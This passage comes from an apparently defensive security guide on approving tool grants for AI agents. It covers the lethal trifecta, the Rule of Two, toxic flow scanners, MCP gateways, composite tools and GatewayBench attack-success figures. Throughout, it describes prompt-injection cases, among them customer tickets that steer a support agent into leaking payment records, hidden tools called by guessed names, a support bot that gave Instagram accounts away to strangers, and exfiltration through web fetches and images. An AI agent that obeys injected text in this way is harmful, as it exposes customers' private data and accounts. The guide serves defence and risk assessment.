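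Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, which his trifecta leaves out. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked each pair of properties as "safe", even though untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write freely, but only to systems that aren't sensitive, such as a sandbox isolated from production. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

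Ayzenberg's reply answers most of the objection, but the approver now has to decide which systems count as sensitive. Consider an agent that reads outside web pages and can delete pages from the company's public website. Someone who took B to mean only private data would conclude that the agent has just A and C. On Ayzenberg's reading, the website is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

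Meta describes the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes. An agent that creates and approves payments but reads only trusted records can access sensitive systems (B) and change state (C) without processing untrustworthy input (A). It therefore satisfies the Rule of Two but violates the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson called for.

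### Toxic flow analysis and Snyk Agent Scan

Invariant Labs, which is owned by Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and records properties of each tool, such as how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether the tool can send data out. It then searches the graph for harmful sequences and scores them. The analysis can also use records of what agents did in production.

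Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak needs an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a "public sink", which corresponds to O. A destructive flow needs an untrusted-content tool and an irreversible tool that can do damage, such as one that deletes files or sends money. One tool can fall into several of these categories. The data leak flow is the lethal trifecta, and the destructive flow covers much of the harm the trifecta misses.

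The scanner that applies these rules is Snyk Agent Scan, formerly MCP-scan. According to Snyk's documentation, it finds the agent configuration files on a computer, connects to the servers listed in them and retrieves the servers' tool descriptions. It then runs local checks and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk's service for analysis.

It accepts individual configuration files, so an approver can use it for the composition check. One file would list the servers in the present role, another would list only the new server, and a third would list them all. Comparing the three reports shows which warnings come from the combination. The files should use the role's own credentials, and the approver has to consider the host's built-in tools separately.

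Running the scanner also carries a risk, because it can only read the descriptions from a server installed on the computer by executing the command in the configuration file, which starts the server. Snyk recommends using a container or virtual machine for servers that the organisation does not yet trust, which presumably include any server awaiting approval.

A report may contain no warnings even when the tools have problems or were never checked. If the scanner cannot reach Snyk's service, it reports an analysis error and does not check the tools for toxic flows. A whitelisted tool appears in green even if the scanner finds a problem with it. The scan also misses anything omitted from the descriptions it reads.

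Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI*, an entry in the technology consultancy's guide to new tools, strongly encourages teams to do this analysis and use scanners such as Agent Scan. It adds that agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, carry the same dangers. If a role includes skills, the approver should label them too, because a skill that looks useful may contain hidden instructions to send data out.

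### Forbidden pairs and a comparison of the rules

A table of forbidden pairs is the simplest way to write down separation of duty. It might bar one role from creating and approving payments, or from placing orders and recording deliveries. These entries are useful even without prompt injection, and a finance department may already have such a list for its staff. But no table of pairs can express the trifecta without also barring harmless roles. If someone tries to judge every pair of tools, the table also grows quickly, from 36 pairs for nine tools to 4,005 for ninety.

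| Rule | Alarm if the role has | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | U, P and O | Theft by a stranger | Deletion, payments and false records |
| Rule of Two | U; P or a sensitive system; and O or C | Theft and most harmful changes that a stranger could cause | Harm that involves no outside text |
| Toxic flow rules | U, P and O, or U and an irreversible tool | Theft and permanent damage by a stranger | Reversible changes and conflicts of duty |
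| Forbidden pairs | Both tools in a listed pair | Conflicts of duty, with or without a stranger | Unlisted pairs and dangers that need three tools |
| Closure with custom outcomes | Everything a listed outcome needs, directly or through other tools | Any outcome for which someone wrote a rule | Outcomes that nobody wrote down |

The rules give different verdicts on ordinary roles, as the next table shows. The only forbidden pair in the table is creating and approving payments, and the closure uses the four outcomes listed earlier. The verdicts come from applying each definition to the labels by hand, not from running a scanner.

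| Role | Trifecta | Rule of Two | Toxic flow rules | Forbidden pairs | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support role before the grant | Pass | Alarm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Support role with the messaging server | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Pass | Alarm |
| Support role with `enable_server` | Pass | Alarm | Pass | Pass | Alarm |
| Reads outside web pages, can delete the company's public ones | Pass | Alarm | Alarm | Pass | Alarm |
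| Creates and approves payments from trusted records | Pass | Pass | Pass | Alarm | Alarm |

Before the grant, the support role passes the trifecta test because its notes stay inside the company. But it has all three Rule of Two properties, since it reads strangers' tickets, looks up private accounts and writes notes. Writing notes falls under property C, which in Meta's diagram includes overwriting or changing state through write actions.

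Whether this is a false alarm depends on what staff do with the notes. A customer could write a ticket that gets the agent to add a note saying a manager has approved a refund. The customer can then steal money without any outbound tool if staff pay refunds based on such notes, but the note is only a nuisance if they always check with the manager. The role passed the check against the custom list only because nobody had thought of this outcome.

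The closure with custom outcomes is the best main check because it can include all the other rules. The trifecta is one line, each forbidden pair is another, and the Rule of Two can be a few lines that lead to "needs supervision". However, the closure only checks for outcomes that somebody has thought of, and a coarse rule can help find the gaps. When the Rule of Two flags the role and the custom list doesn't, the approver should work out what a stranger could do with the role, and either add the missing outcome or record why it would do no harm.

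Teams may use the same name for different tests. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* includes the ability to modify external systems in the private-data part of the lethal trifecta. An agent that can alter a system but can't read private data therefore has that part under GitLab's definition but not under Willison's. An approver told that a role "passes the trifecta" should find out which definition the reviewer used.

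### False alarms

A coarse rule will flag most useful roles. An assistant that reads and answers a person's email has all three of Meta's properties, and so does a coding agent that reads public bug reports and changes private code. These flags are correct, since a stranger's text could reach private data and a way to act on it. But if the rule flags nearly every role in an organisation, it doesn't help the approver decide which to refuse.

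Snyk's audit page *implementing-github-advanced-security-for-code-scanning* (2026) gives a medium risk rating to an agent skill that collects security alerts from GitHub, because the skill reads content that outsiders may have written. The warning is accurate, but the skill cannot do its job without reading GitHub.

Rules that leave out U are even coarser. munio also warns about a role that can read a file and send an email, even with no untrusted text involved, which covers any agent that emails reports. The warning would be justified for an organisation that forbids agents from ever emailing its files, even by mistake, but a false alarm for most others.

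When a vendor reports how many attacks a product detects, the buyer also needs the false-alarm rate. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a trial of a rule engine that monitors the requests programs make to the operating system. The engine flagged 100% of the attacks, but also 100% of the harmless sessions, because its default rules suited ordinary servers and reacted to the normal behaviour of the coding agent under test.

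Defining the outcome more narrowly reduces false alarms without hiding the danger. "A stranger obtains private data" can become "a stranger obtains payment records", with P restricted to `get_payment_history`. The support role with the messaging server then has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 paths instead of 12. This is legitimate if the organisation wouldn't mind a stranger obtaining the order history and contact details, but not if the only purpose is to lower the path count.

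### What a path count can rank

Path counts give a rough order for examining roles. An auditor with forty roles and a week to check them could reasonably start with those that have hundreds of paths, since they have more tools to restrict and more ways for a restriction to miss something. But the count does not measure the probability of a leak. Each of the ten tool chains that Zhao and colleagues attacked was a single path, yet one leaked in eight trials out of ten and another never leaked.

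The count also depends on how a developer divided the functions into tools. If the developer merged the customer database's three lookup tools into one, the support role with messaging would fall from 12 paths to 4 but still have access to the same records. A role whose only tool runs arbitrary commands has just one path, because that tool has all the letters, yet the role is more dangerous than the support role with 12.

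The path count can mislead in the same way when tools are removed. Without `send_sms`, the support role would have 6 paths instead of 12, but the risk may change little because the attacker needs only one path and could still use `send_email`. Removing the remaining 6 paths would prevent the theft, as long as the labels are right, so whether the count is zero matters much more than how large it is.

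Severity needs a separate judgement. For toxic flow analysis, Snyk suggests scoring each flow by how sensitive the data is, how easily an attacker could exploit the flow, how much the agent can reach and where the data would go. The factors are sensible, but Snyk gives no formula for combining them, so two reviewers could score the same flow differently. An approver can record the four judgements in words to avoid the false precision of a single number.

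### How accurate the scanners are

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how accurately Agent Scan finds toxic flows. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) notes that neither Snyk nor Cisco, which makes a competing scanner, has published a reproducible benchmark with known correct answers. It cites Snyk's own figures of 90% to 100% of threats detected and no false alarms on 100 harmless skills. Those figures concern malicious skills, not combinations of tools. Even for skills, no false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

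Snyk's terms make outside testing harder. In its documentation, Snyk classes large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and says it will block accounts used for it. Researchers who want to scan thousands of roles would need a special arrangement with Snyk, the company they are evaluating.

Independent tests of related scanners give reason for caution. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also reports results for Cisco's mcp-scanner, run in offline mode on the tool lists from 1,907 sessions. It detected 15.9% of the tampered cases and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. The scanner had access only to each server's tool list. It missed malicious instructions in unfamiliar wording and changes to a server's code that left the tool descriptions untouched.

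A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of problem it looks for. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, checked its own scanner against 414 manual labels and found that 56% of the scanner's findings were correct. The share was 79% to 93% for problems visible in a short piece of code, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but only 17% to 24% for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as whether some text reaches a command line. Toxic flows also depend on what happens to data later, so the lower range is probably the better guide to them, although nobody has measured a scanner's accuracy on toxic flows.

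Using several scanners isn't conclusive either. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of 61,990 agent skills in a public registry. On a set of cases with reference judgements, 51% to 75% of a scanner's flags were correct, depending on the scanner, and each found 22% to 61% of the skills that deserved a flag. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged also deserved one.

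None of these tests covers combinations of tools, so they can't show how well Agent Scan finds them. Their results do suggest treating a scanner's warnings as leads to investigate, and still relying on the labels and the calculation when it raises none. An organisation can also run a small test by giving a scanner the three support-role configurations. The first two have no theft paths and the third has 12. A scanner that raises no data-leak warning for the third is not ready to check a real grant.

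## What changes when the servers sit behind a gateway

The composition check works only if the approver can see which servers a role has. An organisation with dozens of servers may put a gateway in front of them, and a role's configuration then shows only the gateway's address. In most respects, the only change is that the role gets access to every server behind the gateway by default. But a gateway can also let an agent do something that none of the servers would have allowed its user to do, usually because the gateway calls them with its own credentials.

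### How a gateway merges tools and routes calls

When a client sends `tools/list` to a gateway, the gateway returns one list that combines the tools of every server behind it. In Rodrigues and Vas's sample code, the gateway puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, so GitHub's `create_pr` becomes `github__create_pr`. When the model calls that tool, the gateway splits the name at the double underscore, sends `create_pr` to the GitHub server and passes back the result.

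The prefix is useful because unrelated servers often have tools with the same name. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket servers may each have a `create_issue` tool. In *The MCP Gateway Pattern*, Osorio describes three ways to resolve such a collision. The gateway can add prefixes, an administrator can choose every name by hand, or the administrator can rank the servers so that the highest-ranked one keeps the name. Osorio created ToolHive, software from the company Stacklok that runs tool servers and includes a gateway.

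Ranking is the riskiest of the three for a label record. Suppose a role's `create_issue` writes to an internal tracker, so the approver has marked it C. If someone adds a GitHub server with a higher rank, calls to `create_issue` will file issues on GitHub instead. Outsiders may be able to read them there, so the tool also needs an O. The record should therefore include each tool's server and original name as well as the name the agent sees.

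The client logs in to the gateway, and the gateway logs in to each server. In an example from the software company Red Hat, a developer called Alice uses an agent with three servers behind one gateway. For the code-review server, the gateway exchanges Alice's login token for a narrower one that works only there. For GitHub and a weather service, which don't accept that kind of token, the gateway fetches her GitHub token and a weather key from a store of secrets. No server receives Alice's original token, which a malicious server could have used to act as her on the other two.

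### One grant for every server

Stacklok's *Understanding Virtual MCP Server* describes an engineering team that needs GitHub, Jira, Slack, Confluence, PagerDuty, Datadog, AWS and the company's internal documents. With ToolHive's gateway, the team sets up one connection instead of eight. An approver who labelled the eight servers would probably assign every letter. Outsiders can write GitHub issues (U), Confluence and the internal documents hold private data (P), GitHub can publish text (O), and AWS tools may start or delete systems (C). The role would have the lethal trifecta from its first day, although the request named only one server.

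If the gateway fronts servers *G*₁ to *G*ₙ, the set *S* that the grant adds is *G*₁ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₙ. This gives the agent the same abilities as *n* separate grants. But a team that needed only Jira and Slack would have asked for two servers, and a gateway to eight servers gives it all eight. At the rates in Zhao and colleagues' census, twenty servers picked at random would contain the whole trifecta about 60% of the time.

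The set can also grow after approval. According to Stacklok's *VirtualMCPServer* reference page, the gateway presents whichever servers belong to a named group. Stacklok's *Virtual MCP Server* guide describes a choice between "discovered" and "inline" servers. The approver should find out which the organisation uses, because a server added to the group later may become available to every role that uses the gateway, without a new grant.

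A gateway can hide new tools until an administrator lists them, but this may not be the default. In Stacklok's *Tool aggregation* guide, the default visibility is "allow", and administrators can change it to "deny". If Kubernetes, which runs the gateway, has an older definition of the gateway's settings, it drops the field without an obvious sign when the administrator applies the configuration, and the gateway goes back to "allow". An approver should ask for the output of Stacklok's command that shows whether Kubernetes stored the setting, since the configuration file could contain "deny" while every tool was visible.

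### Composite tools

A composite tool is a single tool that calls several others in a sequence fixed in advance. Rodrigues and Vas give the example of `create_and_notify_ticket`, which creates a Jira issue, posts a Slack message to the person assigned and then emails them. Osorio argues that when a team already knows the workflow, a model that runs it call by call may skip or reorder steps, and nobody can prove that it followed the same path twice.

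A composite adds no new outcomes for a role that can already call all the tools inside it, but it can call tools that the role cannot call directly. ToolHive lets an administrator hide all the underlying tools so that agents can use only composites, and a `tools/list` request then doesn't show what the composites call. The approver therefore has to read each composite's definition and assign it every letter that any of its steps has.

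The letters are still not enough, because the danger also depends on where each step gets its input. Suppose the support team hides its separate tools and gives the agent one composite, `answer_payment_query`. It could be built in either of these ways:

| Step | Labels | Input in version A | Input in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | U | Ticket number from the agent | Ticket number from the agent |
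| `get_payment_history` | P | The account that opened the ticket | An account number written in the ticket |
| `send_email` | O, C | The address on that account | A reply address written in the ticket |

Both versions have all four letters. Version A sends customers their own payment history at the address the company has on file. With version B, a customer can write someone else's account number in a ticket and receive that person's payment history. The attack doesn't need prompt injection, because the gateway copies the account number and address directly into the next calls.

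Version A is also safer than giving the agent the three tools separately. The gateway passes data between the steps without sending it through the model, so an instruction hidden in the ticket cannot change the recipient. But if the composite tool returns the ticket's text, the instruction still reaches the model and could influence how it uses its other tools.

A one-line edit can make a safe composite dangerous. In an example from Stacklok's *Composite tools and workflows*, a workflow scans a code repository for secrets, such as passwords saved there by mistake, and then files a GitHub issue that says only that the scan of a named package is complete. If an administrator edited the issue's text to include the scan's results, the workflow would publish the secrets, but its labels would stay the same. The approver should therefore record which step's output goes into which argument.

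The output a composite returns to the model also needs checking. A ToolHive composite returns the raw output of the last completed step unless its definition specifies an output. In this example, if filing the issue failed, the model could receive the raw output of the secrets scan.

ToolHive derives some of a composite's annotations from its steps. It marks the composite as read-only only if every step is marked read-only, and as destructive or open-world if any step has that mark or leaves it unset. The composite's author can choose more cautious values, but if the author chooses a less cautious value that conflicts with a step, the gateway leaves the composite off the list. This is a sensible way to combine labels, but the annotations are still unverified hints, and the approver has to add P by hand.

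The biggest change is in what a person approves. A host that requires approval for each tool call would require three approvals for the separate support tools but only one for the composite, given before anyone knows what the ticket says. A ToolHive composite can also loop through a list and call a tool once for each item, up to 100 times by default and 1,000 at most, so one approval could cover reading 1,000 customers' records.

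A composite can include its own approval step, but its author has to build it correctly. By default, ToolHive stops the workflow if the person declines. The author can instead let the workflow continue so that it finishes its harmless steps, but must then add a condition to the dangerous step that checks for acceptance. Without that condition, a deployment can go ahead after someone has refused it.

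### Search-and-call tools and code modes

Large gateways often don't list their tools, because the definitions would not fit in the model's context. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes Alibaba Cloud's production gateway. Depending on the model, the context could hold between 98 and 774 of the company's tool definitions, but one security service alone needed more than 921. The gateway offers a search tool instead. The agent describes the task and receives the definitions of the 15 most relevant tools. In the paper's tests, this cut the average number of tokens used to select a tool from about 506,000 to about 21,000.

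In ToolHive, the equivalent functions are `find_tool`, which searches for tools, and `call_tool`, which runs whatever tool the agent names. The host then has a single permission, for `call_tool`, that covers every tool run through the gateway. A host rule that blocks `delete_file` by tool name no longer matches, because `delete_file` is now an argument to `call_tool`. A user who sets the host to always allow `call_tool` has allowed everything the gateway will run for them.

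Rodrigues and Vas warn against a similar design, which they call the God Tool. Their example is `do_anything`, a function that takes the name of an action and its parameters. They object that models choose badly when one tool covers so much. It is also hard to write a useful permission for such a tool.

In the closure algorithm, `call_tool` needs the same kind of extra rule as `enable_server`. The rule adds every tool that the gateway would run for the role. Suppose the support role reaches its ticket, customer and messaging servers through `find_tool` and `call_tool`. Someone who labelled only those two tools by name might give neither a U, P or O label, and so count no flow paths. With the extra rule, the closure contains the original nine tools, and the count includes the 12 paths again.

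A search that returns 15 tools doesn't limit the role to those 15. The search selects tools for relevance, and the agent can search again with different words, including words that an attacker has supplied. Only a separate permission check can limit what the search finds and what the agent can then call. Alibaba Cloud's gateway applies such a check to both searches and calls.

Some gateways let the model write a short program that calls several tools. ToolHive runs scripts in Starlark, a small language similar to Python, and the Bifrost gateway has a tool for this called `executeToolCode`. If the program can only call the role's permitted tools, it makes no new outcomes possible. It can still make an attack harder to notice, for example by encoding customers' records so that a filter for card numbers doesn't detect them.

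If the programs in a code mode can open files or connect to the network themselves, the role gains a way to change files or an outbound route that no server supplied. The approver should give such a code mode all four letters, like any other tool that runs code.

### Calls made with the gateway's credentials

A gateway most clearly creates new access when it uses a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose a trainee on the support team may see only customers in the north of the country. An agent that logs in to the customer database as the trainee can retrieve only those customers' records. If it goes through a gateway whose service account can read every customer's records, it can retrieve them all with the same tool. The gateway has become a confused deputy, and neither the tool list nor the labels would show any difference.

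*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway in production with dozens of servers behind it. According to the paper, most naive designs fail when a tool uses a service account, because anyone who can reach the tool inherits all the account's privileges. The gateway identifies the user, checks that the user is entitled to act through the account, and only then attaches the account's credentials. It records both identities in the audit log. The paper is an experience report and does not measure how often the check prevents misuse.

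The entitlement check alone would not fully solve the trainee's case. Once the gateway attaches the service account, the database applies that account's limits instead of the trainee's. If the trainee is entitled to use the account, the agent can still read every customer's records. A shared account is therefore suitable only if everyone entitled to use it may see all the data it can access. Otherwise, the gateway has to log in to the database as the user or apply the user's narrower limits itself.

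An agent can log in as the user and still be identified in the call. Kumar and colleagues use a form of token exchange that puts the identities of both the user and the agent in one signed token. The agent gets no more access than the user's role allows, and the log shows who asked for the action and which agent carried it out.

A single server may need both arrangements. In another of their examples, an employee asks an assistant to summarise unread mail, and a nightly program compiles the team's calendar from the same Office 365 server. The assistant should see only that employee's mailbox. The program should use its own account and never be able to obtain a token that lets it act as an employee. The approver needs a separate label record for each arrangement, because the same tools reach different data.

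### The case for a gateway

A gateway is also the best place to enforce rules about combinations, because it handles calls to all the servers behind it. Errico and colleagues propose using one to enforce all the controls in their framework, including the lists of allowed tools that few hosts can apply themselves.

Different teams or users can still get different tools through a shared address. Stacklok's *Introducing Virtual MCP Server* describes a frontend team and a platform team, each with its own gateway to only the servers it needs. Red Hat uses a single gateway and filters its tool list by the signed-in user's permissions. Either approach gives the approver a specific list to check for each role.

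A gateway can also restrict a tool's arguments for everyone at once. ToolHive can limit a web-fetching tool to the company's own domains, which removes its O as long as outsiders can't read anything those sites receive. It can also preset a parameter, such as a repository name. The approver should check that the agent can't override the preset value, because otherwise it doesn't restrict the agent.

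A program could run the composition check automatically whenever the configuration changed. It could request each role's tools from the gateway, look up their stored labels and run the closure algorithm, then block the change if it made a forbidden outcome possible for any role. ToolHive does a small check of this kind when it refuses to list a composite whose annotations contradict its steps, though it considers one composite at a time and not the rest of the role.

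Investigations also become easier. Kumar and colleagues recall being asked in a security review what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. They answered with a single query of the gateway's log, which they say was impossible when each server kept its own log.

However, a gateway can't control calls that don't pass through it, such as the editor's own file access in the Cursor and Jira demonstration, or calls to a server that an employee connects directly.

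Errico and colleagues also acknowledge that a gateway can add delay, takes work to run and can become a single point of failure. The organisation has to decide in advance whether the gateway will "fail open", letting calls through unchecked if the permission checks stop working, or "fail closed", blocking them. Only failing closed is acceptable for a role whose safety depends on the gateway blocking certain tools.

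A gateway makes the approver's job easier than direct connections do if it gives each role a separate view of the tools. If it shows every role the same list, the job becomes harder, because approving a request for one tool grants them all.

### Why hiding a tool is not enough

Removing a tool from the list doesn't necessarily stop an agent from calling it. A gateway that forwards any name it receives in a `tools/call` message will run the tool even if the agent never saw it listed. The names are often easy to guess, since many servers publish their code and the gateway's prefix usually follows a pattern. An attacker can put `github_create_issue` and its arguments in a ticket for the agent to read.

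Models also call unlisted tools without an attacker's help. In *GATEWAYBENCH*, a test of seven gateways, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often skipped the search step and called tools whose names it had made up. Such calls usually fail, but a made-up name may match a real tool that the administrator has hidden.

Several products therefore check permissions again when the call arrives. Red Hat's gateway compares the named tool with the user's permissions for that server. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) describes an identity product that returns only the tools a user or agent is entitled to, then checks again before a call runs. ToolHive answers a direct call to a hidden tool with an "unknown tool" error. These descriptions come from the vendors, so an approver should confirm them on the organisation's own gateway.

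Hiding a tool still has some value, because the model can't follow instructions hidden in a description it never receives. A search tool can undo part of this benefit by returning too much. Zheng and colleagues found that the search in Enkrypt's gateway gave the agent internal commands, connection settings and the configuration of its safeguards. An approver should check a few raw search results for secrets.

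### Attack success in GatewayBench

GatewayBench compares gateways that show the agent every tool at once ("flattened") with those that make it search for tools ("hierarchical"). Zheng and colleagues tested four flattened gateways (AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX) and three hierarchical ones (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost).

The benchmark has 524 tasks, and the main results come from 450 of them, in customer management, finance and travel. A third are ordinary tasks, a third include a harmful request from the user, and a third include a harmful instruction from a source other than the user, which is the kind of attack that matters most for an approver. Software judges each run by examining what the agent changed. The experiments used two models and two agent programs, with 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 unrelated tools added to each task.

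This table gives the average results with no added tools. The attacks are those whose instructions came from outside the user's request.

| Model and agent program | Attacks that succeeded, flat | Attacks that succeeded, search | Ordinary tasks completed, flat | Ordinary tasks completed, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 60.5% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47.2% | 30.9% | 87.2% | 85.1% |
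| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 42.5% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 71.8% |

The first row makes searching look much safer than it is. GPT-5.1 agents often failed to use the search tools properly, so they failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. With Enkrypt's gateway, GPT-5.1 completed only 23.3% of the ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this a collapse in capability and warn against reading it as resistance to attack.

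The second row is the fairest comparison, because agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with either design. Searching reduced the number of successful attacks by about a third, but nearly one in three attempted attacks still succeeded.

Almost all of this improvement came from attacks in which the malicious text arrived through a tool, for example in its description. These made up 102 of the 150 outside attacks. With GPT-5.4, they succeeded about 54% of the time on flat gateways with no added tools and about 31% on search-based ones. In the other 48, the malicious text was in the data the agent worked with, as it would be in a customer's ticket, and success rates on the two designs differed by at most about three percentage points. A search-based gateway would therefore probably do little to protect the support role, whose main danger is the text of its tickets.

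The search-based gateways also differed from one another. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tools succeeded about 20% of the time on Bifrost, 33% on Strata and 41% on Enkrypt. Zheng and colleagues attribute Bifrost's low rate to its shortened tool descriptions, which cut off the malicious text before the agent could read it. An attacker who knew this could try putting the malicious text in the part that remains, but the benchmark did not test this.

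A search tool makes little difference if the agent can already see the full list of tools. AgentCore provides both, but agents used the search tool in at most 19 of 1,800 runs under any of the three set-ups. An approver who sees a search function in a product's documentation should check whether the gateway still sends every tool to the model.

Each result comes from a single run. With 150 attacks for each gateway, chance could move a gateway's rate by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. The gap between the two designs is large enough to take seriously, but the order of gateways with similar results may be due to chance.

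With GPT-5.4, adding 1,500 tools raised a flat gateway's token use from about 8,300 to 233,300 per turn, while the average for search-based gateways rose only from 9,100 to 12,600. Performance changed less, with average success on ordinary tasks falling from 87.2% to 83.3% for flat gateways and staying at about 85% for search-based ones. These results are better evidence than the limit of 10 to 15 tools that Rodrigues and Vas recommended but withdrew in October 2026 because they could not trace its numbers to production records.

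GatewayBench cannot show whether adding servers creates dangerous combinations. It takes the names and descriptions of the added tools from real servers, but every call to one returns an error, so an attacker could not use any of the 1,500 added tools to read a private record or send it out. It also uses a language model to remove any server related to the task. On flat gateways, the success rate of attacks through tools fell from about 54% to 45% with GPT-5.4 as the tool list grew, but this result can't be used to predict what would happen if the added tools worked.

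A test of combinations would need working tools. Researchers could give an agent one server that reads strangers' messages and another that reads private records, then add a server that can send email through the gateway. Comparing the number of leaks before and after the addition would measure the risk an approver has to judge.

### Checks for a gateway

These five checks supplement the ordinary composition check. The approver should run them on the organisation's own gateway with harmless test data.

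1. **Test each role separately.** Request the tool list through the gateway with the role's own credentials, add the tools that the host supplies, and check the result. A check of everything behind the gateway would probably fail, but it wouldn't show which roles were dangerous.
2. **Expand composite tools.** Replace each composite with its steps, and record where every step gets its input. Do the same for `call_tool` and any code mode, using all the tools that they can reach for this role.
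3. **Deny new servers by default.** Add a harmless server to the gateway's group and request the role's list again. If the new server's tools appear, or the role can call them, later additions will bypass the approver.
4. **Carry the user's identity through.** Make the same request as two users who have different rights to the underlying data. If both receive the same records, the gateway is probably using a shared account.
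5. **Enforce permissions at the call.** Choose a tool that the role should not have and call it by its exact name. Try this directly, through `call_tool` and from a script if the gateway runs code, because a gateway could refuse one route and leave another open.

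## What to do when the check finds a dangerous combination

If the support role got the messaging server, it would have 12 theft paths. The approver can refuse the server, limit what the agent gets, add a control that stops some calls, or accept the risk. Only some of these options remove every usable path, and they differ in how much of the team's work the agent can still do.

### Refuse the grant

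If the team refuses the new server, the role stays as it was, with 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 paths. Refusing requires no new software or maintenance. The agent can't reply to customers by itself, but the team may keep much of the benefit. The agent can already write internal notes, so it can draft a reply as a note for an employee to check and send.

The employee has to read the draft, since a malicious ticket could get the agent to include another customer's details. If the approver refuses the server, a team that badly wants it may connect it to an agent on somebody's own computer, which no approver has checked. Telling the team which part of the combination caused the refusal helps it ask for something smaller.

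Some tools should be refused however useful they are. In June, Willison (2026) described how strangers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link a new email address to the accounts. The bot could take a user through the entire account recovery process. The attackers didn't hide an instruction in anything, so a filter for injected text would have found nothing. In a support role, a tool that changes login details lets a stranger take an account with one successful request.

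### Grant only some of the tools

The approver can also grant part of the server or remove tools that the role already has.

| Change to the role with messaging | Theft paths |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Withhold `send_sms` | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |
| Remove `get_payment_history` | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Withhold `send_sms` and `send_email` | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Remove all three customer lookups | 2 × 0 × 2 = 0 |
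| Remove both ticket tools | 0 × 3 × 2 = 0 |

Removing `get_payment_history` helps more than its 8 paths suggest, because it protects the most sensitive records. But neither that nor withholding `send_sms` removes the combination. To remove it, the approver has to choose one of the three parts and remove every tool that supplies it.

Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest part to remove. But the team requested the new server to give the support role that ability, so they might prefer to remove the customer lookups instead. The agent could then answer questions about opening hours or returns and leave account questions to staff.

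*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) reports experiments at Microsoft on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and hides hostile instructions in the data. One defence had a model choose the tools each task needed and removed the rest before the agent started. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) explains that this kind of filter does not do better because it either blocks a tool entirely, which can prevent the task, or allows it with any arguments, including the attacker's.

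The approver should narrow the credential along with the tool list. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes MiniScope, a system that computes the smallest set of permissions for an agent's plan and asks the user to approve it. MiniScope ranks permissions by whether one includes another, then uses estimated costs to choose among the remaining options. There may be more than one smallest set, with none containing another. Google, for example, lists the permissions that authorise each function of 517 APIs, and where a function has several, the developer needs only one and chooses which. The approver should compare what data each set reaches, not just how many permissions it contains.

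### Restrict recipients and other parameters

The support agent has to write to customers, so the obvious restriction is to limit its messages to customers on file.

This stops an instruction to send payment records to an arbitrary address. But an attacker may be a customer, and at many companies anyone can become one by placing an order. That attacker can ask for another customer's payment history and receive it at their own address on file. The role still has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths.

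A stricter rule would let the agent look up only the customer who opened the ticket and write only to that customer's address. Every path would then return a customer's data to that customer, which the company doesn't forbid, so the count for theft would be 0. But the agent could no longer help someone with an order someone else placed. On a real help desk, `search_tickets` would need the same limit, because other customers' tickets can contain private details.

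The rule also depends on the role's other tools. With a tool like the one Meta's support bot had, an attacker could replace the address on file and then receive the reply there. The content of the message matters too. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reports that those emails could contain images from outside websites, and that opening such an email sent data to the attacker in the request for the image. A restricted email tool should therefore send plain text or block outside images.

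The credential will rarely enforce such a rule. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an OAuth permission covers a kind of action, such as making a transfer, but not the amount or the recipient. The restriction has to come from the server, a gateway or some other software that inspects the call. *Beyond OAuth* proposes permissions that cover the details of the user's task, and reports that its system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call in AgentDojo and one other deployment. These results come from the system's own developers, and attackers who adapt to a defence have broken others that did well on fixed tests.

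### How the web-fetch restriction failed

Claude's web-fetch tool had a well-designed parameter restriction that still leaked data. Claude can remember private details from a user's earlier conversations, and a fetch tool can send data out in the address it requests. Anthropic therefore allowed the tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The design had impressed Willison (2026) because software enforced the rule and a hostile page could not get Claude to visit an address with the user's secrets added to it.

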